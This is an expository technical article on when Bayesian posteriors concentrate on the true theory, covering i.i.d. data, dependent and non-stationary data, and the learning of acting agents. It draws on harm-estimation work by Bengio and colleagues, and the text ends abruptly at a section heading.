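# Bayesian learning and harm estimation when the data are not independent and identically distributed

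## What is posterior dominance, and why does it hold for i.i.d. data?

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of candidate theories, gives each a weight, and revises the weights by a fixed rule as observations arrive. The best-known guarantee for this method concerns data that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each observation is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, as with repeated tosses of the same coin. With such data, if the learner gave the true theory some weight at the start, that theory's weight tends to 1. In the long run the true theory therefore outweighs all its rivals combined, which is called posterior dominance.

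The guarantee matters when an agent must judge how likely an action is to cause harm without knowing for certain how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this problem to consulting a committee of wise humans whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the correct member may be outvoted and the committee may approve a harmful action. The agent could instead rely on the most pessimistic member's estimate, but it would then often be needlessly cautious. Neither approach would be necessary if further data identified the correct member.

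### Theories, weights and Bayes' rule

Here, a theory is a probability distribution over the whole sequence of observations. "The coin lands heads with probability 0.7 on every toss, whatever came before" is a theory, because it fixes a probability for every possible run of heads and tails. "The coin favours heads" is not a theory, because it doesn't specify those probabilities. Statisticians also call a theory a hypothesis or a model.

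The prior weight of a theory is the probability the learner gives it before seeing any data, and the posterior weight is the probability after. Bayes' rule connects them. Write T for a theory, D for the data, w(T) for the prior weight and P(D | T) for the probability of the data under the theory. Then

w(T | D) = w(T) × P(D | T) / [the sum of w(S) × P(D | S) over all candidate theories S].

The denominator is the same for every theory and only makes the weights add up to 1, so it cancels when the learner compares two theories. The posterior odds are then the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one theory divided by their probability under the other.

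A theory with prior weight zero keeps weight zero whatever the data, because Bayes' rule computes the new weight by multiplying the old one. Posterior dominance therefore requires realizability, meaning that the true theory is among the candidates and has positive prior weight.

### How the odds move

Let T now be the true theory and R a rival, with i.i.d. observations z₁, z₂, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood ratios into a sum:

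log [w(T | D) / w(R | D)] = log [w(T) / w(R)] + Σ log [P(zᵢ | T) / P(zᵢ | R)].

Each observation adds one step to the log odds. The steps are independent and identically distributed, and, as Bengio and colleagues note, their mean is the relative entropy of the truth against the rival (also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence). Relative entropy is the expected log likelihood ratio when the data come from the truth, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two theories assign the same probabilities to everything. If the theories differ, the log odds therefore form a random walk with upward drift, and by the law of large numbers they grow without limit.

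Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the rival theory is that it is fair. Each head adds log(0.7/0.5), or about 0.336 nats, to the log odds of the true theory, and each tail subtracts about 0.511 nats. Because heads are more common, the log odds still rise by an average of 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or about 0.082 nats, per toss. If the learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 against the true theory, the log odds start at −log 99, or about −4.6 nats. At the average rate, it takes about 56 tosses for the odds to become even.

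This is only an average, and individual runs vary widely. The change in log odds per toss has a standard deviation of about 0.39 nats, so after 56 tosses the log odds have a standard deviation of about 2.9 nats, and odds of 18 to 1 in either direction are not unusual. After 200 tosses the mean log odds are about 11.9 nats, or roughly 140,000 to 1 for the truth, but the fair coin still has the higher posterior probability in about one run in fifty. A theory closer to the truth takes far longer to overtake. Against a theory with heads probability 0.69, the log odds rise by only about 0.00024 nats per toss on average, so erasing the same initial deficit takes some 19,500 tosses.

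### From one rival to infinitely many

The odds of each rival against the truth go to zero, so if the learner considers finitely many rivals, the sum of the odds also goes to zero and the argument is complete. With infinitely many rivals the argument has a gap, because the odds can each go to zero at different rates while their sum stays large.

One way to close it uses a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game is the standard picture. The odds of a rival against the truth behave like this. In the coin example a head multiplies the fair coin's odds by 0.5/0.7 and a tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.3, and the average multiplier is 0.7 × (0.5/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.5/0.3), which is exactly 1. (The expected odds thus stay at 99 for ever, even though the actual odds fall to zero on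 practically every run. A few very rare runs with enormous odds hold the average up.)

We can split the rivals into a finite group and a remainder with very little prior weight. The combined odds of the finite group go to zero by the log-odds argument. The combined odds of the remainder are a nonnegative supermartingale that starts small, so they are unlikely ever to grow much. If they start at 0.0001, the probability that they ever reach 0.01 is at most 1 per cent. We can make the remainder's prior weight as small as we like by enlarging the finite group, so the combined odds of all the rivals also go to zero.

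### Doob's theorem

The classical argument for the same conclusion is more general. Joseph Doob presented it at a colloquium in Lyon in 1948, and the proceedings appeared in 1949. His lecture applied martingales to the law of large numbers and to statistical estimation (Locker, 2009, *Doob at Lyon*). A martingale is a supermartingale whose expected next value equals its present value.

*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) states the result for a theory drawn at random from the learner's own prior and i.i.d. data generated from that theory. If different candidate theories are different distributions and some mild technical conditions hold, then with probability 1 the posterior weight of every neighbourhood of the drawn theory tends to 1.

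The proof starts with any yes-or-no question about the theory, such as whether the heads probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The learner's probability of "yes" is a martingale, because today's probability is the average of the probabilities the learner might hold tomorrow. Martingales that stay within fixed bounds converge, and this one converges to the probability of "yes" given the whole infinite sequence of observations. An infinite sequence of tosses determines the answer, since the long-run frequency of heads equals the heads probability. The limit is therefore 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Miller spends most of the proof showing that a measurable function can recover the theory from the infinite data, a step that looks like a formality, and regards Doob's original justification as barely an outline.

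The theorem's "with probability 1" covers the draw of the theory from the prior as well as the draw of the data, so the posterior can be wrong on a set of theories if the prior gives that set total weight zero. Miller reports the objection that a prior with all its weight on a single theory satisfies the theorem, even though the posterior is then wrong whenever any other theory is true.

### Why countability helps

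If the list of theories is countable (it can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends), the result holds for every truth with positive prior weight, not just for almost every truth drawn from the prior. The exceptional theories have a total weight of zero, and the weight of a set is the sum of the weights of its members, so none of them can have positive weight. We therefore no longer need to imagine that the truth was drawn at random from the prior.

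Bengio and colleagues record this as their Proposition 3.1. The true theory belongs to a countable set of distinct theories, it has positive prior weight, and the data are i.i.d. draws from it. Then, with probability 1:

- the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1, and that of every other theory tends to 0;
- from some finite time onwards, the true theory has a higher posterior weight than any other single theory.

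The second part follows from the first, since a theory with more than half of the total weight must have more weight than any other. Bengio and colleagues derive their bound on the probability of harm for i.i.d. data from this second part. But the proposition gives no value for the finite time, and an agent cannot observe that the time has passed. The coin with heads probability 0.69 shows how late it can be. They point out that the central limit theorem would give rates of convergence if the variances of the steps in the log odds had a common finite bound, which is an extra assumption about the candidate theories.

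The result depends on three conditions. First, the prior weight must be positive, because a theory that starts with zero probability keeps it under Bayes' rule. Second, the theories must be distinct. Two theories with identical probabilities have a likelihood ratio of 1 on any data, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. This is fairly harmless as long as only the shared predictions matter. Third, the data must be i.i.d., which is a demanding condition for an agent that learns while it acts, because its behaviour changes as it learns. To meet this condition, Bengio and colleagues suggest that one could run a fixed behaviour policy many times and then sample individual transitions at random from the records.

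### Uncountable classes

Many statistical models have uncountably many theories. For example, a learner who spreads the prior evenly over all heads probabilities between 0 and 1 gives each single value a weight of zero. The countability argument then does not apply, and Doob's theorem does not guarantee correct learning at a particular value such as 0.7. The posterior still concentrates correctly in this case. According to *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification*, David Freedman showed that if an observation can take only finitely many values, the posterior concentrates correctly at every truth in the support of the prior, meaning every truth whose neighbourhoods all have positive prior weight.

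An example in *On Bayes Procedures* (Schwartz, 1965) shows how positive prior weight on the truth can stop a Bayesian estimate from converging to the wrong value. Each theory has a parameter θ, with 1 ≤ θ < 2. For θ = 1, the observations are uniform between 0 and 1. For larger θ, they are uniform between 0 and 2/θ, so the interval's length approaches 1 as θ approaches 2. If the truth is θ = 1, the likelihood of a larger θ after n observations is (θ/2)ⁿ. This is highest near 2, so with an evenly spread prior the Bayesian estimate converges to 2. If θ = 1 has positive prior weight, however, the posterior concentrates on it. With half of the prior weight on θ = 1 and the other half spread evenly, the odds in its favour are about 50 to 1 after 100 observations.

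There are worse cases than this one, which one might dismiss as a quirk of labelling because theories with θ near 2 make almost the same predictions as the truth. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, found Doob's result entirely satisfactory if nature draws the parameter by a known random mechanism. But if the parameter is fixed and the prior is a convenience, the statistician needs to know which truths are exceptional. Freedman gave an example with countably many possible observations in which, as Schwartz describes it, the exceptional set is the complement of a set of the first category. This means that the posterior fails at almost all truths in the topologist's sense, although the prior gives them a combined weight of zero. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, added what they called fairly natural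 counterexamples in the common problem of estimating a distribution's location.

Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, argues that priors can go wrong in practice as well as in contrived examples, and illustrates this with a mistake encountered while reviewing another analyst's work. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions. Its two settings are a guess at the distribution and a concentration, which measures how many observations the guess counts for. Draws from this prior can come arbitrarily close to any distribution, so it seems to rule nothing out. But every draw is discrete, and data from a discrete distribution tend to contain repeated values. Continuous data contain no repeats, and a learner who is unsure of the concentration treats their absence as evidence that the concentration is large. The learner therefore trusts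 the guess more as the data accumulate.

The posterior's limit then depends on the tail of the prior on the concentration. With a half-normal prior, the posterior still converges to the truth. With a half-Cauchy prior, which has a much heavier tail, it converges to the guess, whatever the data. With an exponential prior, it converges to a mixture of the two. If that prior makes the guess worth one observation on average, solving Linero's limiting equation gives a mixture of about 68 per cent truth and 32 per cent guess.

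### What Schwartz's theorem restores

Lorraine Schwartz's remedy was to require more than positive prior weight on ordinary neighbourhoods of the truth. Her theorem has two main conditions. First, for every ε > 0, the prior must give positive weight to the set of theories whose relative entropy from the truth is below ε. Second, some statistical test must separate the truth from all theories outside a given neighbourhood of it, with error probabilities that go to zero uniformly over those theories. The posterior weight outside the neighbourhood then tends to zero with probability 1 under that particular truth.

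The proof repeats the log-odds argument with groups of theories in place of single ones. Because of the test, the average likelihood of the distant theories, relative to the truth, shrinks exponentially at some rate r. The nearby theories lose at most about ε nats per observation, so their combined likelihood shrinks at a rate of at most about ε. If ε is smaller than r, the nearby group outweighs the distant one by a factor that grows exponentially. A cluster of theories with nearly zero relative entropy thus replaces the single theory with positive prior weight used in the countable case. Linero's prior contains no such cluster, because it produces only discrete distributions and the truth is continuous.

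Prior weight on distributions that are close to the truth in the ordinary sense, but not in relative entropy, does not guarantee convergence, as another of Schwartz's examples shows. The truth is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The alternative with parameter θ is close to uniform when θ is small, but its density between 0 and θ is only e to the power −1/(θ + θ²). An observation falls in that interval with probability θ, and when it does, the alternative's log-likelihood drops by 1/(θ + θ²) nats relative to the truth. The average loss is therefore 1/(1 + θ) nats per observation, which rises towards 1 as θ shrinks and the alternative gets closer to uniform. If the prior thins out exponentially fast towards θ = 0, the posterior does not converge to the truth. With a uniform prior on θ it does, because enough weight lies on values of θ so small that no observation has yet fallen between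 0 and θ. The relative-entropy condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

The conclusion is also weaker than in the countable case. All the weight gathers in a weak neighbourhood of the truth, where two distributions count as close if they give similar averages to smooth bounded functions. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) reviews further conditions that statisticians have used to ensure convergence in stricter distances, which compare the densities themselves. It reports that only one known counterexample satisfies Schwartz's relative-entropy condition but still fails to converge in the Hellinger distance, which is one of these stricter distances.

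Schwartz proved these theorems for i.i.d. data but remarked that similar results hold under weak dependence, for instance for certain Markov processes, in which the next observation depends on the past only through the present one. The proof uses independence to make the average log likelihood ratio converge to a fixed value and to make the test's error probabilities shrink exponentially. Data that depend on the past can still meet both requirements if evidence against each rival accumulates at a steady rate.

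## When does the truth fail to win if the data are not i.i.d.?

With i.i.d. data, each observation changes the log odds of the truth against a rival, and the average change is positive and constant. If observations depend on the past, or if their distribution changes over time, the average change is still never negative, but it can shrink. If it shrinks fast enough, even an infinite sequence of observations contains only a limited amount of evidence against the rival, and the truth may never win. Dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for this failure. It can happen with independent data whose distribution changes, and some strongly dependent data identify the truth faster than coin tosses do.

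### The likelihood ratio always settles

Take two theories, the truth T and a rival R. Let Lₜ be the likelihood ratio of R against T after t observations. Each new observation z multiplies this ratio by P(z | past, R) / P(z | past, T). To find the average multiplier when T is true, we weight each possible observation by its probability under T, which cancels the denominator:

Σ P(z | past, T) × [P(z | past, R) / P(z | past, T)] = Σ P(z | past, R) ≤ 1.

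The sum runs over the observations possible under the truth, so it is below 1 only if the rival gives some probability to observations the truth rules out. The rival's likelihood ratio is therefore a supermartingale, as it was for coin tosses, and the calculation doesn't assume independence.

A supermartingale that stays above a fixed bound converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Mayer (2024), in *A characterization of mutual absolute continuity of probability measures*, lists this among Doob's convergence theorems. A likelihood ratio is never negative, so Lₜ has a limit, L∞. If r is the prior odds of the rival against the truth, the truth's posterior weight after t observations is

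1 / (1 + r × Lₜ),

which tends to 1 exactly when L∞ = 0. If L∞ is positive, the weight settles at some value below 1 and the learner stays in doubt for ever. It can't swing back and forth indefinitely, although it can if both theories are false.

With a countable list of rivals, the truth's weight still tends to 1 exactly when the likelihood ratio of every rival with positive prior weight tends to 0. The earlier argument for infinitely many rivals still works because it used independence only to show that each rival's odds go to zero.

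### What the infinite sequence must identify

A general form of Doob's theorem covers dependent data. According to *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009), it requires only that a consistent estimator exist, meaning a rule whose estimates converge to the true theory as the data accumulate. As with i.i.d. data, the guarantee holds with probability 1 under the learner's own prior.

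When a learner gives positive prior weight to each theory in a countable list, it becomes certain of the truth, whichever theory is true, if and only if the infinite sequence of observations is enough to identify the true theory. Doob's martingale argument shows that this condition is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if the true theory's posterior weight always tends to 1, we can identify that theory from the sequence by choosing the one whose weight tends to 1.

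For two theories, identification means that they are mutually singular, i.e. that some set of infinite sequences has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. Two different i.i.d. theories are always mutually singular, because they disagree about the long-run frequency of some event. But theories that are not i.i.d. can differ without being mutually singular, and then the truth can fail to win.

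Dependence causes no such trouble if the theories are stationary and ergodic. A theory is stationary if the probability of each pattern of observations is the same at all times, and ergodic if, in practically every run, the long-run frequency of each pattern equals its probability. Two different theories of this kind assign different probabilities to some finite pattern, so we can tell which one is false from that pattern's long-run frequency in the data. Shalizi notes that two ergodic theories are either identical or have disjoint supports.

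One of Shalizi's examples, the even process, shows how much dependence this allows. The process has two hidden states. In the first, it either produces a 0 and stays there or produces a 1 and moves to the second state, each with probability 1/2. In the second, it always produces a 1 and returns to the first. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length. No fixed number of recent observations is always enough for the best forecast, because in a long block of 1s the forecast depends on whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

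Shalizi uses the even process as a truth that is missing from the learner's list, but we can also consider a list that contains both it and a fair coin. In the first state, the two theories make the same forecast. In the second, the true theory gives a 1 probability 1, so each observation raises its log odds against the fair coin by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The process spends a third of its time in the second state, so the log odds of the truth rise by about 0.23 nats per observation on average. This is nearly three times the rate when the truth is a coin with heads probability 0.7 and the rival is still a fair coin. A learner who starts with odds of 99 to 1 against the truth reaches even odds after about 20 observations of the even process on average, compared with 56 tosses of the 0.7 coin.

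Evidence between two ergodic theories doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of observations. Shalizi defines a rival's divergence rate as its long-run relative entropy per observation. If this rate is positive and the log likelihood ratio per observation converges to its long-run average, the rival's likelihood ratio against the truth shrinks exponentially. If the rate is zero, the two theories may still be mutually singular, in which case the truth wins, but more slowly than exponentially.

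The truth can fail to win if the data are stationary but not ergodic. Suppose that someone picks one of two coins at random, with heads probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and tosses it forever. The true theory describes this procedure, including the random choice of coin, while the rival assumes that the heads probability is 0.7. If the person picks the 0.7 coin, the likelihood ratio of the rival to the true theory tends to 2, because the true theory gives that coin a probability of only 1/2. With even prior odds, the true theory's posterior probability then tends to 1/3.

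### Independent observations that change over time

For independent observations whose distribution changes, the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani found the exact condition in 1948. It uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If the two theories give observation z the probabilities p(z) and q(z), the squared Hellinger distance is

d² = Σ (√p(z) − √q(z))².

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 2 if they have no possible observation in common. (Some authors halve it, which makes no difference here.)

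Let dₜ be the distance between the truth's and the rival's distributions for observation t. Kakutani assumed that at every t the two theories agree about which events have probability zero. Under that assumption, as *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part II* (2021) states the theorem, there are only two possibilities:

- If the sum of the dₜ² is infinite, the theories are mutually singular, and the truth's posterior weight tends to 1 with probability 1.
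- If the sum is finite, the theories agree about which sets of infinite sequences have probability zero, and with probability 1 the truth's weight stays away from 1.

The proof uses the overlap Hₜ = Σ √(p(z) q(z)), which equals 1 − dₜ²/2. When the truth generates the data, Hₜ is also the expected factor by which observation t multiplies the square root of the rival's likelihood ratio Lₜ. Because the observations are independent, the expected value of √Lₜ is the product of the overlaps up to time t. The expected value of Lₜ never exceeds 1, which is enough for the expected value of √L∞ to equal the infinite product. Since √L∞ is never negative, its expected value is zero exactly when L∞ = 0 with probability 1. So L∞ = 0 with probability 1 exactly when the infinite product is zero. If all the overlaps are positive, this happens exactly when the sum of the dₜ² is infinite.

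*Orthogonality of invariant measures for weighted shifts* (2023) shows that the infinite product determines whether the theories are mutually singular even without Kakutani's assumption. *On Kakutani's Dichotomy Theorem for Infinite Products of not Necessarily Independent Functions* (Ritter, 1979) states the dichotomy under a one-sided assumption, which lets one theory exclude observations that the other allows. If the rival excludes some possible observations, however, the truth can win in some runs and fail in others.

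### Two rivals that fade into the truth

Suppose the truth is a fair coin, and the rival gives toss t a heads probability of 1/2 + εₜ. When the bias εₜ is small, the squared Hellinger distance is about εₜ², and the expected evidence for the truth (the relative entropy) is about 2εₜ² nats. Whether the truth wins therefore depends on whether the squared biases have a finite sum.

Let εₜ = 0.4/t, so that the rival gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the first toss, 0.7 on the second and 0.54 on the tenth. The total expected evidence for the truth is then only about 0.73 nats, 0.51 of it from the first toss. The product of the overlaps converges to about 0.85, so the truth never wins. If the prior odds are even, the final log odds average 0.73 nats, or about 2 to 1 for the truth, but their standard deviation is about 1.3 nats. If the first toss is heads, the rival's odds are multiplied by 1.8.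 The later tosses usually provide too little evidence to reverse this, so the rival stays ahead for ever in most such runs.

If εₜ = 0.4/√t, the truth wins, but very slowly. The expected evidence for the truth after n tosses is about 0.45 + 0.32 ln n nats, which is 2.7 nats after a thousand tosses and 4.9 after a million. If evidence accumulates at this expected rate, a learner who starts with odds of 99 to 1 against the truth needs about 420,000 tosses to reach even odds. The evidence still varies widely between runs at that point, with a standard deviation of about 3 nats.

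In both cases the data are tosses of a fair coin, so they are i.i.d. But the guarantee for i.i.d. data doesn't apply, because the rival theory treats the tosses differently from one another. Whether the truth dominates the posterior therefore depends on the rival theories as well as on how the data arise.

A similar boundary applies to measurements with random errors. Suppose the truth is pure noise and the rival adds a shift hₖ to measurement k. *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part II* includes a theorem, proved by Shepp in 1965, that if the density of the noise meets a regularity condition, the two theories are mutually singular exactly when the sum of the squared shifts is infinite. Enough data will therefore rule out a rival whose shifts shrink like 1/√k, but may not rule out one whose shifts shrink like 1/k.

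If the total expected evidence is finite, the truth can't win, but an infinite total doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose that an alarm sounds at time t with probability 1/t² under the truth and e^(−t²) under the rival, independently at each time from t = 2 onwards. An alarm is overwhelming evidence against the rival, and the expected evidence per observation rises towards 1 nat, so the total is infinite. But alarms are so rare that the squared Hellinger distances, at about 1/t², have a finite sum. In half of all runs the alarm never sounds, and in those runs the odds of the truth fall to roughly half their starting value.

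### Forecasts that depend on the past

Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev, in *On the question of absolute continuity and singularity of probability measures* (1977), extended Kakutani's criterion to arbitrary random sequences. In their version, the distance dₜ compares the two theories' forecasts of observation t given everything up to time t − 1, so both dₜ and the sum of the squared distances depend on what has happened so far.

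The criterion requires local absolute continuity, meaning that any finite run of observations that is possible under the truth must also be possible under the rival. *Countable state shifts and uniqueness of g-measures*, by Johansson, Öberg and Pollicott, gives the theorem in a form that covers the case where the truth fails to win. The sum of the squared distances is finite with probability 1 under the truth if and only if the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to the rival, meaning that every set of infinite sequences with probability zero under the rival also has probability zero under the truth. When these conditions hold, the truth's odds against the rival stay finite with probability 1 under the truth.

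The proof also shows that, with probability 1, the truth wins in exactly those runs in which the sum of the squared Hellinger distances is infinite. It caps each step's log likelihood ratio at 1 in absolute value, then splits the sum of the capped ratios into a predictable part that never decreases and a martingale with bounded steps. Both parts converge when the sum of the squared distances is finite.

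Whether the truth wins can thus depend on early observations. Suppose the first observation is a fair coin toss under both theories. If it lands heads, all later observations are tosses of a second coin, whose probability of heads is 0.7 under the true theory and 0.5 under the rival. If it lands tails, all later tosses are fair under both theories. The truth therefore wins in half of all runs, and in the other half its posterior weight stays at its prior value.

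Johansson and colleagues also give an example with unlimited memory. Each observation is +1 or −1, and the probability of +1 depends on a weighted sum of all previous observations, with positive weights a₁ for the most recent, a₂ for the one before it, and so on. Two theories share this mechanism, but one assumes an endless run of +1s before the first recorded observation and the other an endless run of −1s. After n recorded observations, the assumed past still affects the forecast through the weights from about aₙ onwards. The squared Hellinger distance between the two forecasts is therefore of the order of the square of the sum of those weights.

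If the weights are proportional to 1/i to the power 1.4, the squares add up to infinity, and the learner eventually becomes certain which history is true. If the power is 1.6, the squares have a finite sum, and the learner never becomes certain. Johansson and colleagues interpret the second case to mean that no test based on the observations can tell the two histories apart with probability one. The truth therefore wins in the process that depends more strongly on the distant past.

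The criterion's sum can be finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so a rival that satisfies the condition and survives in some run must eventually make almost the same forecasts as the truth in that run. Mayer gives another test that depends only on the distant future. It takes the overlap between the two theories' forecasts of all observations from time n onwards, given the past, and lets n grow. If the two theories allow the same finite runs, they assign probability zero to the same sets of infinite sequences exactly when this overlap tends to 1 with probability 1 under both. Mayer regards this test as more theoretical than the sum of squared distances, whose terms the learner can compute one step ahead. The early observations don't affect the test's result, but they can largely determine the limit of the posterior odds.

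### One unlucky observation

The simplest failure is Remark B.2, in an appendix to the paper by Bengio and colleagues. It has two theories, and each observation is 0 or 1. The first observation is 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with probability 1 under the rival. Under both theories, all later observations are tosses of a fair coin.

Let δ = 0.05 and give the truth a prior weight of 0.1. With probability 0.95 the first observation is 0, which the rival excludes, and the truth's posterior weight becomes 1. With probability 0.05 the first observation is 1, and the truth's weight becomes

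(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.0055.

No later observation can change this weight, because the two theories make the same predictions from here on. The odds against the truth, which started at 9 to 1, stay at 180 to 1 forever. The rival's likelihood ratio converges to 20 with probability 0.05 and to 0 otherwise, so the average of its limit is 1, as the supermartingale property allows.

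In this example the truth usually wins because the rival gives probability 1 to the first observation being 1. If that probability is 0.999 instead, the truth never wins. Its weight stops at about 0.991 if the first observation is 0, and at about 0.0055 if it is 1. The learner gets only one informative observation. If it could repeat that observation independently, the original rival would survive n repetitions with probability 0.05ⁿ, and the truth would soon win.

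The observations in Remark B.2 are independent under both theories, so the failure comes from the change in their distribution. Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues state that the i.i.d. assumption in their proposition on posterior dominance is necessary, and they cite Remark B.1 as the example. But the data in Remark B.1 are i.i.d. tosses of a fair coin, and the fair coin has no prior weight. That example shows that the truth needs positive prior weight, as they write in the remark. Remark B.2 is the relevant example, because the truth has positive prior weight and the theories are distinct, yet with positive probability the truth's posterior weight does not tend to 1. Bengio and colleagues use Remark B.2 for a different purpose, to show that a general lower limit on the truth's posterior weight is nearly as strong as it could be.

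Calling an assumption necessary here means that we can't simply drop it. The truth can still win when the data are not i.i.d., as the even process shows.

### Markov data that keep testing every rival

Milz, Shapiro and Zhou (2026) prove in *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* that the posterior converges for a practical class of dependent data. A decision maker observes a context, such as the season or the state of the economy, which takes finitely many values and follows a Markov chain with known transition probabilities. The context affects the distribution of a second quantity, such as customer demand, and the decision maker must learn an unknown parameter of this distribution from past contexts and demands.

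Their theorem requires the chain to be irreducible, meaning that it can get from any context to any other, and aperiodic, meaning that it isn't locked into a cycle of fixed length. The remaining conditions concern the model and the prior:

- the possible parameters form a compact, convex set with a nonempty interior;
- the prior density on this set lies between two positive constants;
- the probability density of the second quantity is always positive and varies continuously with the parameter;
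- the logarithm of that density stays within an integrable bound.

Under these conditions, the average log-likelihood per observation converges to its long-run value for all parameters at once, as it does with i.i.d. data. The rest of the proof follows the i.i.d. case. The posterior density shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, at any rate below ε, on the set of parameters whose long-run average log-likelihood is at least ε below the best. If the true parameter is in the set of candidates and no other parameter gives the same distributions in every context, the posterior concentrates around it.

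Irreducibility matters because it makes the chain keep returning to every context. Suppose a rival is wrong only about one context, which occurs in 5 per cent of periods, and that its error there is as large as mistaking a coin with heads probability 0.7 for a fair one. The log odds of the truth then rise by about 0.0041 nats per period on average, a twentieth of the rate for the coin. Erasing initial odds of 99 to 1 against the truth takes about 1,120 periods instead of 56, but the evidence keeps accumulating. If the chain could leave that context for good, evidence against the rival would stop accumulating once it did.

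Milz and colleagues also assume that decisions don't affect the contexts or the second quantity, and that the decision maker observes both directly. In their inventory example, the shop sees how much customers wanted to buy, regardless of how much it stocked. They distinguish this setting from adaptive control and reinforcement learning, where learning and control are tightly coupled.

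## How can an agent's own actions keep it from learning which theory is true?

Unlike the shop in the inventory example of Milz and colleagues, many agents see only the results of the actions they take. A doctor who never prescribes a drug doesn't find out how patients fare on it. Even an agent that always applies Bayes' rule correctly can therefore stop getting evidence against a false theory, because it no longer does anything that would produce that evidence.

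### Does Bayes' rule change?

When an agent acts, a theory T has to give the probability of each observation given the past and the action just taken. The agent also has a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action given the past. If the agent takes actions a₁, a₂, … and observes o₁, o₂, …, the probability of the whole record under T is

Π π(aₜ | past) × P(oₜ | past, aₜ, T).

The policy's factors don't contain T. They multiply the numerator of Bayes' rule and every term of the denominator by the same amount, so they cancel:

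w(T | record) = w(T) × Π P(oₜ | past, aₜ, T) / [the sum of the same expression over all candidate theories].

The learner can thus use the same formula as before and ignore how it chose its actions. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (Du, Nair and Janson, 2025) uses this fact in its proofs. The terms for the choice of action don't depend on the unknown parameter, so they cancel when the posterior is normalised.

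The cancellation requires that the actions depend only on the recorded past, and perhaps on randomness unrelated to which theory is true. It fails if whoever chose the actions knew something that isn't in the record. For example, if a doctor examined the patients and gave the stronger drug to those who looked worst, the choice of drug is evidence about how ill each patient was, so its probability belongs in the likelihood.

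The agent's choice of action does affect how much it can expect to learn from each observation. On average, an observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by the relative entropy between their forecasts for the action taken. If the two theories give the same forecast for that action, the observation leaves the log odds unchanged.

The posterior still converges, because the likelihood ratio of the rival theory to the true one remains a supermartingale under every policy. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) shows that under general conditions an agent's beliefs converge to a limit, which need not be concentrated on the true parameter.

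Du and colleagues give conditions under which the prior eventually ceases to matter. In one of their settings, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options whose payoffs are normally distributed with known variance and unknown means. If the number of times the agent tries each option grows without limit, and the prior density is bounded, continuous and positive at the true means, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the observed average payoffs. This may happen very slowly, because the number of times an efficient policy tries the inferior options grows only logarithmically with the total number of trials. An agent that permanently stops trying an option doesn't meet the first condition.

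### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent that treats its own actions as if a better-informed party had chosen them will draw false conclusions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. A model learns from the records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A spectator using the model can correctly infer from the expert's choice of box 1 that the prize is there.

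Now suppose that an agent uses this model to imitate the expert without knowing where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the agent picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this pick as the spectator would, its probability that the prize is in box 1 becomes

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

If the agent had picked box 2, it would be equally sure that the prize was in box 2. The correct probability is still 1/2, because a random pick gives no information about the boxes. Half the time the agent finds the frog, which rules out a prize in box 1. The agent has already ruled out a prize in box 2, because the expert would have opened box 2 if the prize were there. Both arrangements now have probability zero, so Bayes' rule can't be applied.

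Ortega and colleagues note that the problem remains even if the expert and the outcomes are unpredictable. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90 per cent of the time, and the agent makes a long series of picks before looking inside either box. The agent samples each pick from the model's current forecast and then conditions on that pick. The first pick raises the probability that the chosen box is the right one to 0.9, so the second pick agrees with the first with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The series has the same distribution as the picks of an expert who faces a randomly drawn arrangement. By Doob's theorem, the agent becomes certain of one arrangement, but the real boxes had no influence on which one, so it is wrong half the time.

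The remedy is to treat one's own actions as interventions. In the notation of causal inference, the agent conditions on do(a), meaning that it set the action to a itself, instead of on a. This removes the factor for the probability of the action from the posterior:

w(θ | do(a), o) ∝ w(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where θ is the arrangement of the boxes and o is what the agent finds. Picking box 1 now leaves the probabilities at 1/2, and finding the frog there shows that the prize is in box 2. This is the formula that remained after the action probabilities cancelled. Ortega and colleagues point out that control theory and reinforcement learning use it as a matter of course, because they don't treat actions as random variables. An action only selects which distribution the next observation comes from. The error threatens agents built from models that predict actions and observations alike, such as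 language models trained on records of human behaviour.

Applying the remedy requires knowing what causes what. If someone always puts the prize in the box the agent has already picked, the agent is right to be certain the prize is there. The distinction also makes no difference if the agent sees the arrangement before it acts, since it then can't learn anything more about the boxes from its own action.

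### An agent that gives up too soon

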